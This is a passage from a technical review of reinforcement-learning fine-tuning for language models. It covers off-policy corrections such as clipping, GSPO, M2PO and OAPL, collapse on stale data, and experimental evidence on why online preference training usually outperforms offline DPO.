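$$\min\big(wA,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where ε is usually about 0.2. A token in a good response stops contributing a gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token in a bad response stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. This introduces another bias, because the clipped tokens no longer count at all.

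Clipping doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the old copy. Ritter and colleagues point out that every ratio is 1 at the first update after a refresh, so a large first step can take the policy far away without any clipping. After that, clipping removes gradients but can't pull the policy back. Clipping also puts no upper limit on the ratio, and so on the weight, of a token in a bad response if that token has become more likely since the old copy generated it.

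An ordinary software setting can switch off clipping. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) used verl, a common training library, with an option that recalculates the "old" probabilities using the current model at the start of each update. With one update per batch, this compares the policy with itself, so every ratio is 1. In 21 runs with stale data, no tokens were clipped at any update. The recalculation removes the mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model, but the ratios also no longer reflect how stale the data is.

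### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to token ratios because each one relies on a single sampled token, whereas importance sampling works by averaging over many samples. This objection is only partly convincing, since training does average over the many tokens in a batch. They also argue that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction should too. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

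$$s = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

If a response has a ratio of 1.01 at each of its 1,000 tokens, taking the 1,000th root of the product reduces its weight from 21,000 to 1.01. This removes most of the noise but also most of the correction.

GSPO clips whole responses, with much narrower limits than GRPO. Zheng, Liu and colleagues let the probability ratio, taken as a geometric mean over tokens, range from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above. A good response of 1,000 tokens can therefore become about 1.5 times as likely before GSPO clips it, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times as likely.

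"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compared GSPO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, splitting each batch into four updates. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens but learned more from the same compute. It also remained stable without reusing the old policy's choice of sub-networks, which GRPO needed. After each update, about 10% of the sub-networks that processed a given response changed, so the ratios between new and old token probabilities fluctuated, while the probability of the whole response was steadier.

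Clipping may be the more important part of GSPO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports that, on the same model, removing the ratio from the weights but keeping the clipping gave a training curve that mostly overlapped with GSPO's. If so, GSPO works mainly by leaving out responses that have drifted too far. The drawback, as *HISPO* (2026) notes, is that GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit. A few passages that have changed a lot can cause thousands of usable tokens to be discarded.

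### Capping the weights

Truncated importance sampling keeps the token ratios but limits how large they can get, for example with a weight of

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; 2\right)$$

It gives too little weight to tokens that the policy now strongly favours, but no single token can dominate an update.

Pan tested it on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each run lasted 100 updates, and the copy of the model that generated the training data was refreshed only every 64 or 96 updates.

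| Updates between refreshes | No correction | Truncated importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 74–78% | 76–81% |
| 96 | 10–28% | 76–79% |

The uncorrected runs at 96 reached 73–74%, then fell after update 80. By the refresh, the KL divergence between the old copy and the policy was 7 to 9 nats per token. On a geometric average, the policy assigned the old copy's tokens about a thousandth or less of the probability the old copy had assigned them.

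These results also show how easily such comparisons go wrong. In Pan's initial tests, a new method that doesn't use the old copy's probabilities beat truncated importance sampling. In one set of runs, a faulty queue had trained the model on its first batch for 33 updates in a row, and every run with truncation ended with a reward near zero. With a new batch for each update, the reward reached 0.70. The new method still did better in those runs, but in the runs with periodic refreshes, the two methods performed equally well once Pan had corrected the random seeds.

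### Good results before a collapse

*Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested much older data, storing each batch for 256 updates before using it once. The first 256 updates therefore used responses from the starting model. GRPO with ordinary clipping stayed stable but lost accuracy. Without clipping, GRPO initially did much better on the old data, sometimes matching GRPO with fresh data, but then collapsed. The old responses evidently still contained much of what the model needed to learn.

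Clipping lost some of this information because it mostly removed tokens where the model's predictions had been uncertain. Many were words that begin or connect steps of reasoning, such as "First", "Thus" and "simplify". With the 32-billion-parameter model, clipping removed only 1.22% of tokens, but these apparently included many of the important ones.

Their method, M2PO, limits the average squared log ratio over a batch instead of giving every token the same limit. It removes the most extreme tokens until this average is at most 0.04. Squaring prevents positive and negative log ratios from cancelling out. M2PO removes only tokens that PPO could clip, meaning good tokens that have become more likely and bad ones that have become less likely. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it removed 0.06% of tokens. The table shows averages over eight mathematics benchmarks.

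| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

GSPO also remained stable on this data but lost accuracy, scoring 43.2 with the 4B model. TOPR, which gradually reduces the influence of failed responses, and three other methods became unstable early in training. Each score in the table comes from its run's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, so the scores don't show what happened later in the run.

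Tian and colleagues went further, making 1,024 updates between refreshes, and traced the collapse to particular tokens. They loosened the clipping limits to 0 and 5 and looked for tokens in bad responses that had become more than 10,000 times less likely. Removing only those tokens did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. The token ratios were biased because they did not account for how unlikely the policy had become to reach those later tokens. The later tokens often had ordinary ratios of their own, so clipping left them in.

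The method, μ-GRPO, therefore drops any bad response that contains such a token. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut total training time by a factor of 1.5 on average. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 48.2, compared with 50.3 for standard GRPO and 41.2 for GRPO with ordinary clipping on equally old data. Dropping responses means the model no longer trains on a representative sample of its failures, but the dropped failures are ones it has almost stopped producing.

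### Accepting old tokens as new

Li and colleagues' Selective Importance Sampling (SIS) corrects only some tokens. At each position, it finds the largest ratio $M$ among the old copy's most likely tokens, usually the top ten, and accepts the logged token with probability $w/M$. An accepted token gets a weight of 1, and a rejected token keeps its ratio $w$.

The accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution, apart from a small error from considering only the top ten. Suppose the old copy chose equally between two tokens and the current policy gives them 60% and 40%. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so SIS always accepts the more likely token and accepts the less likely one two-thirds of the time, which gives the correct 60 to 40 proportion. However, SIS also trains on the rejected tokens. With those included, the total weights are 0.50 and 0.47, closer to the old copy's equal split than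 to the current policy. SIS probably helps more by leaving out much of the noisy correction than by making the data on-policy.

On four mathematics benchmarks, adding SIS raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.1 to 52.6 with GRPO, from 51.2 to 55.1 with DAPO and from 52.4 to 53.5 with GSPO. Li and colleagues then increased the number of updates per batch from 4 to 8 and 16. Accuracy fell for all three algorithms, with and without SIS, but each was still more accurate with SIS.

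### OAPL: regression on old samples

Ritter and colleagues avoid importance weights altogether. Their method, OAPL, starts from the objective of reward minus KL divergence, but measures the divergence from μ, the copy that wrote the data, and not from a fixed reference model. Rearranging the known solution to this problem gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

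$V^*$ is the optimal value of the prompt. It is an average over responses from μ, and the training batch already contains such responses. OAPL therefore estimates it from a group of $G$ samples, without a critic:

$$\hat{V}(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

It then trains the policy to make the two sides of the first equation agree, using the squared error

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{G} \left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y_i) - \hat{V}(x)\big)\right)^2$$

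Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The loss then sets these targets:

| β | Estimated optimal value | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.9 times as likely as under μ | 0.70 times as likely |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 4.0 times as likely | 0.0002 times as likely |

The estimate approaches the group's average reward of 0.25 when β is very large and the best reward, 1, when β is very small. If all eight answers have the same score, the target leaves their probabilities unchanged.

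At the first update after a refresh, π equals μ and the log ratio is zero, so the gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with $r - \hat{V}$ as the advantage. As an answer's log ratio approaches its target, the gradient shrinks, and if the policy overshoots, the gradient reverses, a correction that clipping can't make. The target for wrong answers is also finite, so the loss doesn't keep lowering their probability indefinitely, as the unmodified policy gradient does on a fixed log of answers.

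The equation holds for every response, whichever model generated it, so a perfect fit gives the best policy even on old data. The ratio still appears in the loss, but only as a logarithm. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the log ratio for the whole response is about 10, which is much easier to handle than a weight of 21,000, the product of those ratios. TBRM uses a similar squared error but takes the value from the model's own raw scores. In their experiments, Ritter and colleagues set β separately in the value estimate and in the loss, which makes tuning easier, but the targets no longer match the exact solution.

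In the first experiment, OAPL trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, with the generator refreshed every 50 updates. It beat GRPO on three sets of competition problems, although GRPO's data was never more than one update old and GRPO also corrected for the mismatch between the generation and training programs. OAPL's responses remained varied, while GRPO's became much less so. OAPL was still stable when the generator was refreshed every 100 updates.

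The programming experiment had a much longer lag between generating responses and training on them. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generated eight responses per problem. After problems with no correct response were discarded, the model was trained for one epoch, or about 400 updates. It then generated new responses to 4,000 of the problems and was trained for four more epochs. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO.

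OAPL used about 200,000 generated responses and DeepCoder about 650,000. DeepCoder's total falls to about 580,000 if its responses with a shorter length limit are counted as half. The claim of equal accuracy relies on Ritter and colleagues' own test of DeepCoder, because they could not reproduce its published score of 60.6%. They also chose the best of four OAPL checkpoints using the same test problems. The evidence that OAPL used fewer responses is therefore stronger than the evidence about how the two models rank.

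### What a refresh adds

The programming run had only one refresh, so it was close to offline training. But in a refresh, OAPL replaces the old responses with new ones generated by the improved policy, and from then on it measures the KL divergence from that policy.

The starting model gives the best answer to the earlier question, "What is 15% of 80?", only 5% of the time. With β at 0.5, perfect training raises this to 17%. If that policy becomes the new μ, a second round raises it to 39% and a third to 62%. In principle, a developer could reach 62% in one round by dividing β by three. But that round would have to learn from the starting model's samples, and a set of eight includes the best answer only 34% of the time, compared with 78% after one round of training and 98% after two. After a refresh, the scorer also rates the new policy's own answers, including any mistakes that training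 on the old data has made more likely.

Tian and colleagues measured the benefit by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 4,096 updates and varying only the number of refreshes. The last row of the table shows results for training on a single fixed dataset.

| Updates per dataset | Datasets generated | Average on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 47.3 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 48.0 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 46.1 |
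| 4,096 | 1 | 45.7 |

Standard GRPO, which generated new data 1,024 times, also scored 47.3. A few refreshes were enough to match it in this experiment, but using none lowered the score by about two points.

### Where performance starts to fall

Even slightly stale data can reduce accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy began to fall somewhere between 4 and 16 updates per batch, yet M2PO tolerated a lag of 256 updates, OAPL about 400 and μ-GRPO 1,024. These figures are not strictly comparable. After the initial phase, all of M2PO's data was at least 256 updates old, while μ-GRPO's data was new after each refresh and about 512 updates old on average.

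The loss function explains part of the difference. Ordinary clipping discards more useful tokens as the data gets older, but removing it leads to collapse. M2PO and μ-GRPO stay stable longer because they remove a small number of harmful updates. OAPL has no weight that grows as the policy changes, and neither does a method for diffusion language models, which write many tokens in parallel. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this method trained stably with 24 updates per batch, and attributes the stability to weights that do not depend on the current policy.

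The learning rate matters as well, because staleness counts updates and not how far each one moves the model. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters without any extra correction for staleness. Both sizes gave the same results:

| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
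|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | collapsed | collapsed | stable | stable |
| 16 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | stable |
| 32 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Updates before collapse | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Stability depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more, so doubling the interval requires roughly halving the learning rate. With 32 updates between refreshes and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the 3B model remained stable for 1,400 updates.

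Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate doubled that time regardless of the refresh interval, although Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh. A short run at a low learning rate can therefore look stable only because it ends before it would collapse.

The limit doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Pan's uncorrected runs with a refresh every 64 updates had a product of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. That is 40 times the level at which the Llama models collapsed, yet the runs ended at 74–78% after 100 updates. Pan used a different model, easier problems and a small KL penalty. A staleness limit in updates is therefore useful only together with the model, loss and learning rate that produced it.

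## Does online training give a better model, and why?

Online training gives a better model in most direct comparisons, although a developer can get most of the benefit by refreshing the training data only occasionally. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the current weights were copied to the generator, which writes the training answers. The offline run never updated the generator, so every answer came from the starting model. Because the answers didn't come from a different model, the comparison measures the effect of the data's age.

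For mathematics, each training pair was a correct and an incorrect answer, as judged by a verifier. For general instructions, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and each pair was the answers that a fixed reward model scored highest and lowest. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares the trained model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers.

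| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not reported | not reported | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

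Offline DPO achieved about half of the online gain on MATH500 and AlpacaEval. Refreshing every 100 updates achieved the full gain on MATH500, and refreshing every 10 achieved nearly all of it on AlpacaEval. The small differences between refresh rates probably mean little, since the standard errors are between 1 and 2 points on both tests and refreshing every 5 updates did worse than every 10.

Here, whether the data was online or offline mattered more than the choice of loss. Switching from offline to online data while keeping DPO added 5.0 points on MATH500 and 29.9 on AlpacaEval. Replacing DPO with GRPO while keeping the data online lowered the scores by 0.6 and 7.9 points.

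The mathematics comparison is flawed because the reference model moved along with the generator in the semi-online and online DPO runs but stayed fixed in the offline run. The online policy could therefore move further from the starting model, which may account for some of its lead. On the general instructions, the reference model stayed fixed in every run, so this can't explain the 30-point gap. Those scores have a different weakness, because the reward model gave longer answers higher rewards and answers grew longer in the online and semi-online runs. AlpacaEval's length adjustment only partly corrects for this.

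Online training also improves scores only on the task it rewards. Online DPO with only the WildChat prompts lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0.

### Why should fresh answers help?

In these experiments, the online learner had more information than the offline one. A verifier checks answers against the correct one for each problem, so every new answer it checks adds a fact that the offline data did not contain. A reward model trained on other people's comparisons also adds information each time it scores a new answer.

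An online advantage is harder to explain when both learners have only the same set of human comparisons. The offline learner trains on them directly, while the online learner uses them to train a reward model, which then scores new answers. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, neither of these steps can add information about what people prefer. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore ask why online training so often gives a better model.

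They also prove that DPO and online training should end at the same policy under three assumptions: the reward model and the policy can express the same scoring functions, training finds the exact optimum, and the network can represent the best policies. The proof uses the identity behind DPO, which lets a policy act as a scorer of answers. DPO picks the policy whose scores best fit the human choices. Online training picks the reward model that best fits the same choices, then finds the best policy under that model. By the same identity, this policy and the reward model predict the same choices, so if both methods search the same set of functions, they find the same best fit.

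The proof doesn't require a large or varied dataset, so any actual difference between online and offline training must come from where real training departs from the proof's assumptions.

### One loss, two sources of answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested several possible causes of the gap. They used four public datasets of comparisons. Three covered summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the fourth contained votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Like Gao and colleagues in their work on over-optimisation, they treated a large model's preferences as the truth. They used this "gold" model, which had 11 billion parameters, to relabel every pair.

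The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained on these pairs using IPO, a method closely related to DPO. For the online policy, a preference model of the same size first trained on the same pairs. The preference model then labelled pairs of fresh answers, and the online policy trained on those labelled pairs with the same IPO loss.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, not at equal compute. They measured each policy by its win rate against a fixed strong policy. In both settings, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The online policy generally had the higher win rate at the same divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

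They then tested five explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data contains more varied answers | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline answers are poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Barely better than the starting policy |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy as a judge with the quality of its writing | Preference models judge better than policies, but a policy's accuracy does not predict how well it writes |
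| The loss compares answers instead of imitating good ones | Fine-tune only on the better answer in each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The test with reordered data is the most informative. An offline learner that receives an online run's pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from rounding errors. Shuffling keeps every pair, but the policy being trained on a pair is then no longer the one that generated it. Heavy shuffling lowered performance and light shuffling did not, which agrees with the evidence that training tolerates moderately stale data.

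The result with high-quality answers contradicts the usual theory of offline preference training, which predicts that the learner will improve on the policy that generated its data. In this experiment, the data came from a policy much better than the starting one, yet the learner's win rate stayed low. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes any possible answer could appear in the dataset.

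Offline training worked better with pairs in which one answer came from the starting policy and the other from an online policy after 800 updates. Pairs from the online policies after 800 and 4,000 updates worked less well, although their answers were better. Offline training seems to need data close to what its policy already generates, at least at the beginning, and an online run always starts with such data.

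### Good judges can be poor writers

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also be used to judge which of two answers is better. Its choice is the answer whose probability has risen more, or fallen less, relative to the starting policy. This choice matched the gold model's in about 60–70% of the dataset's pairs for offline policies and in less than half for online policies, even though the online policies wrote better answers.

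A policy that learns to rank answers correctly doesn't necessarily learn to generate good ones. Suppose the starting policy gives a good answer and a bad answer a probability of 10% each, and training lowers these to 1% and 0.1%. The policy now ranks the two correctly, because the bad answer's probability fell further. But 98.9% of its outputs are now other answers, and the dataset doesn't determine whether those are any good.

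Tang and colleagues found something similar in real training. The average log-probability of the preferred answers fell in all of their runs, and it fell most steeply offline. An online policy can also shift probability to other answers, but it then samples from those answers and gets them scored.

Tang and colleagues also tried a different loss, fine-tuning only on the better answer in each pair, and the shuffled online data then worked about as well as online training. This suggests that the order of the data matters because lowering the probability of a bad answer is useful mainly while the policy still writes it, whereas raising the probability of a good answer is useful at any time. Once the policy has stopped writing a bad answer, pushing it down further can disturb other answers without removing any real mistakes. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it would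 also account for the collapse of offline methods that keep pushing down old failures.

### Answers the dataset does not cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical reason for the gap. It concerns coverage, meaning how much probability the source of the data gives to the answers that a trained policy might write. They assume that the reference model wrote the dataset, and define global coverage as the existence of a number $C$ such that, for every possible policy π and every answer,

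$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{global}}$$

This must hold even for a policy that always writes the same strange text, so $C_{\text{global}}$ is at least one divided by the probability of the reference model's least likely answer. If that answer is 20 tokens long and each token has a probability of one in a million, $C_{\text{global}}$ is at least $10^{120}$. Local coverage requires the same inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so its constant, $C_{\text{local}}$, can be much smaller.

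They prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while online training needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. If ε is the average squared error in the learned rewards on the dataset, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ offline}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ online}.$$

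The constant appears because the policy may generate an answer up to $C$ times as often as it occurs in the dataset, so an error on that answer counts up to $C$ times as much.

To see why DPO needs the stronger condition, suppose the reference model writes answers A and B about half the time each, and a third answer, gibberish, once in a million times. The dataset contains only A and B.

| Policy | A | B | Gibberish | KL divergence from the reference model |
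|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 60% | 40% | almost 0% | 0.02 nats |
| Broken | 6% | 4% | 90% | 12.1 nats |

DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio between A and B has changed. That ratio is 1.5 in both rows, so both policies have the same loss. An online learner with the broken policy would sample the gibberish nine times out of ten, and the KL penalty would then push the policy back.

The online guarantee follows from a short argument. If every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, the reference model itself is a possible solution with no KL penalty. The best policy must do at least as well, so its penalty cannot exceed the most it could gain in reward, which gives

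$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

This limit can be loose. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, it is 20 nats, and a policy at that distance could make one answer 485 million times as likely as before, so local coverage is still a substantial assumption. The result also doesn't mean that online training is safe with a poor reward model.

Song, Swamy and colleagues tested their account with a hybrid method, HyPO. It applies DPO to the fixed pairs, but also samples fresh answers from the current policy to calculate a KL penalty. Nobody scores these answers, so any improvement must come from better control of policy drift. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the results were:

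| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Unscored samples alone therefore improved the policy by 4 to 6 points. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so poor coverage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues tested whether a more varied dataset would be enough. Their result doesn't refute the coverage theory, which also concerns answers that become likely during training and that any fixed dataset might lack.

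### Checking may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues attribute online training's advantage mainly to the possibility that judging a finished summary requires a simpler function than writing one. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a limited set of comparisons can be enough to train a good reward model but not a good policy. Online training then searches only among policies that are best under some simple reward model, while DPO searches among all policies.

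DPO seems to train a scorer as well, but its scores have to come from next-token probabilities. To choose the next token well, a policy must in effect estimate how good every possible continuation is, while a reward model only has to score the text it is given.

Their experiments used the same summarisation task and the same family of Pythia models. They trained the reward model on the same human comparisons as offline DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model. Then they sampled 25 fresh answers per prompt, let the reward model rank them, and ran DPO with the best and worst as a pair. The win rates in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* are against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

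| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (start) | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| DPO on fresh answers from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on fresh answers from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Each run in the last two rows used a single batch of fresh answers from the starting model, although Swamy and colleagues call these runs online. They are closer to the offline run of Lanchantin and colleagues, which also trained on the starting model's answers, ranked by a learned scorer. So there seem to be two separate gains, one from replacing the human pairs with scored answers from the model itself and another from refreshing those answers as the model changes.

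Part of the gain from replacing the human pairs may have arisen because those pairs used answers from many other models. Swamy and colleagues built a new dataset from the starting model's own answers, with GPT-4o choosing the better one in each pair. Offline DPO on this dataset roughly matched DPO on fresh answers from the starting model. Sampling again from the offline DPO model still improved the policy, so starting with better-matched data did not remove the benefit of refreshing it.

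The direct evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them comes from comparing models of different sizes. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 6.9 billion at picking the best of up to 25 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, whereas a larger policy wrote better summaries. Separate reward models also predicted held-out human choices more accurately than DPO policies did, as Tang and colleagues had found.

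Swamy and colleagues then tested two tasks where checking an answer should be no easier than writing one, so the online advantage should disappear. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries. Fresh answers raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than before. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. To predict this score, the reward model would need the text of that summary, and a policy that had the text could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a further round with fresh answers scored 0.352.

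### How well the two explanations fit

| Finding | Poor coverage | Checking is easier than writing |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored fresh answers improve DPO | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| HyPO remains behind PPO | Does not explain it | Explains it, since HyPO has no separate reward model |
| A small reward model works as well as a large one | Does not address it | Explains it |
| Little online gain on two-word summaries | Fits, since there are far fewer possible answers | Explains it |
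| No online gain with ROUGE-L | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| The same pairs work worse in random order | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |

The ROUGE-L result supports the explanation based on the difference in difficulty, but it would also follow from any explanation in which online training relies on an accurate reward model. A reward model without access to the human summaries can't reliably rank answers by their overlap with them. Swamy and colleagues also expect the gap to vanish with unlimited human data. When they varied the amount of data, the gap stayed roughly constant, which is compatible with their hypothesis only if even the full dataset was far too small to determine the best policy.

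Both explanations may be right, because they describe different benefits of online training. Fresh samples let the learner measure and limit its drift, and a separate reward model can extract more information from scarce comparisons. The effect of the order suggests that an online learner also benefits from making mistakes less likely while it is still making them. The advantage of online training is less puzzling with a verifier, because every score also gives the learner new information.

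### DPO against PPO, and newer comparisons

Earlier researchers mostly compared offline DPO with online PPO, so both the loss and the data differed. In 2024, Shusheng Xu and colleagues improved the implementation of PPO and found that it did better than DPO. They argued that DPO's loss permits some undesirable policies that PPO would rule out. Hamish Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the data, the training procedure and the loss. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy and using a loss that compares answers bring separate benefits. They also found no clear advantage to online training when the range of the offline data already included the answers that the reward model scored highest.

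In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented many algorithms in the same software and used them to train Qwen 2.5 models on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The preference methods learned from the models' own answers, and supervised fine-tuning used the reference solutions. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are online methods related to GRPO.

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model |
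|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 |
| Offline DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 |
| Offline IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 |
| Online SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 |
| Online GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 |
| Online CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 |

On GSM8K, the best online method led DPO by 8.9 points and supervised fine-tuning by 3.6 at 1.5 billion parameters, but was slightly behind both at 0.5 billion. Li attributes much of the difference on GSM8K to producing answers in the expected format. On the harder MATH problems, the five methods compared differed by only 0.54 points. The 3B and 7B models had no online runs, so the results don't show whether the advantage grows with model size.

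Li's summary is that training online rather than offline adds about 9 points, while the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 point. The 1-point figure comes from 20 variants of DPO, none of which was significantly better than the original. But one of them, SimPO, was 11.5 points worse at 1.5 billion parameters and best of all at 7 billion. The failures of GSPO and CISPO also show that fresh data can't make up for an unsuitable loss or setting.

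GSM8K left little room for improvement in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), because the starting model already solved 94.0% of it. Online GRPO ended at 93.7% and offline DPO at 94.2%, but offline GRPO fell to 87.3% despite using the same loss as online GRPO. On the 2026 AIME, online GRPO solved 20.0% and offline DPO 13.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

Online training can also do worse. *CroCo* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on Danish tasks, using EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more. *CroCo* attributes the difference to biases in an external reward model, which the online policy learned to exploit, whereas the offline learner used the reward model's scores only once, to label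 a fixed dataset. This is another case of over-optimisation, in which fresh answers help only as long as the scorer can judge them.

### Were the offline baselines too weak?

Extra tuning of the online method is unlikely to explain its advantage in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, who tuned the offline method more. They tried three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and two training lengths offline, including runs of 20,000 updates, and compared the pooled results with online training at a single setting. Earlier work had tuned that setting extensively for summaries, but the online advantage also appeared on the other datasets.

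Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO at length, and their offline scores were well above those in earlier publications, so poor tuning doesn't explain their result. The number of updates doesn't explain it either. For the smaller model, a second pass over the human pairs added 2.5 points, while the same number of updates on fresh answers from the offline DPO model added 9.6.

The objection applies more strongly to the other comparisons. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same learning rate and the same β for offline and online DPO on each task, and report no separate search for the best offline settings. Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method. A shared setting isn't necessarily fair, because two methods can need very different ones. When Anand and colleagues trained models offline on logged programs, the useful learning rates were between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶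 could leave a model no better than before. Even at useful rates, training for too long could lead to the collapse described earlier. They used a different loss, so their rates don't carry over to DPO, but one untuned run can clearly make offline training look useless or destructive.

The choice of offline algorithm matters too. In experiments by Ritter and colleagues, OAPL matched or beat GRPO while training on old answers, and PCL-Reasoner improved a strong reasoning model with a fixed dataset. Online training that beats offline DPO therefore may not beat every method that uses old data.

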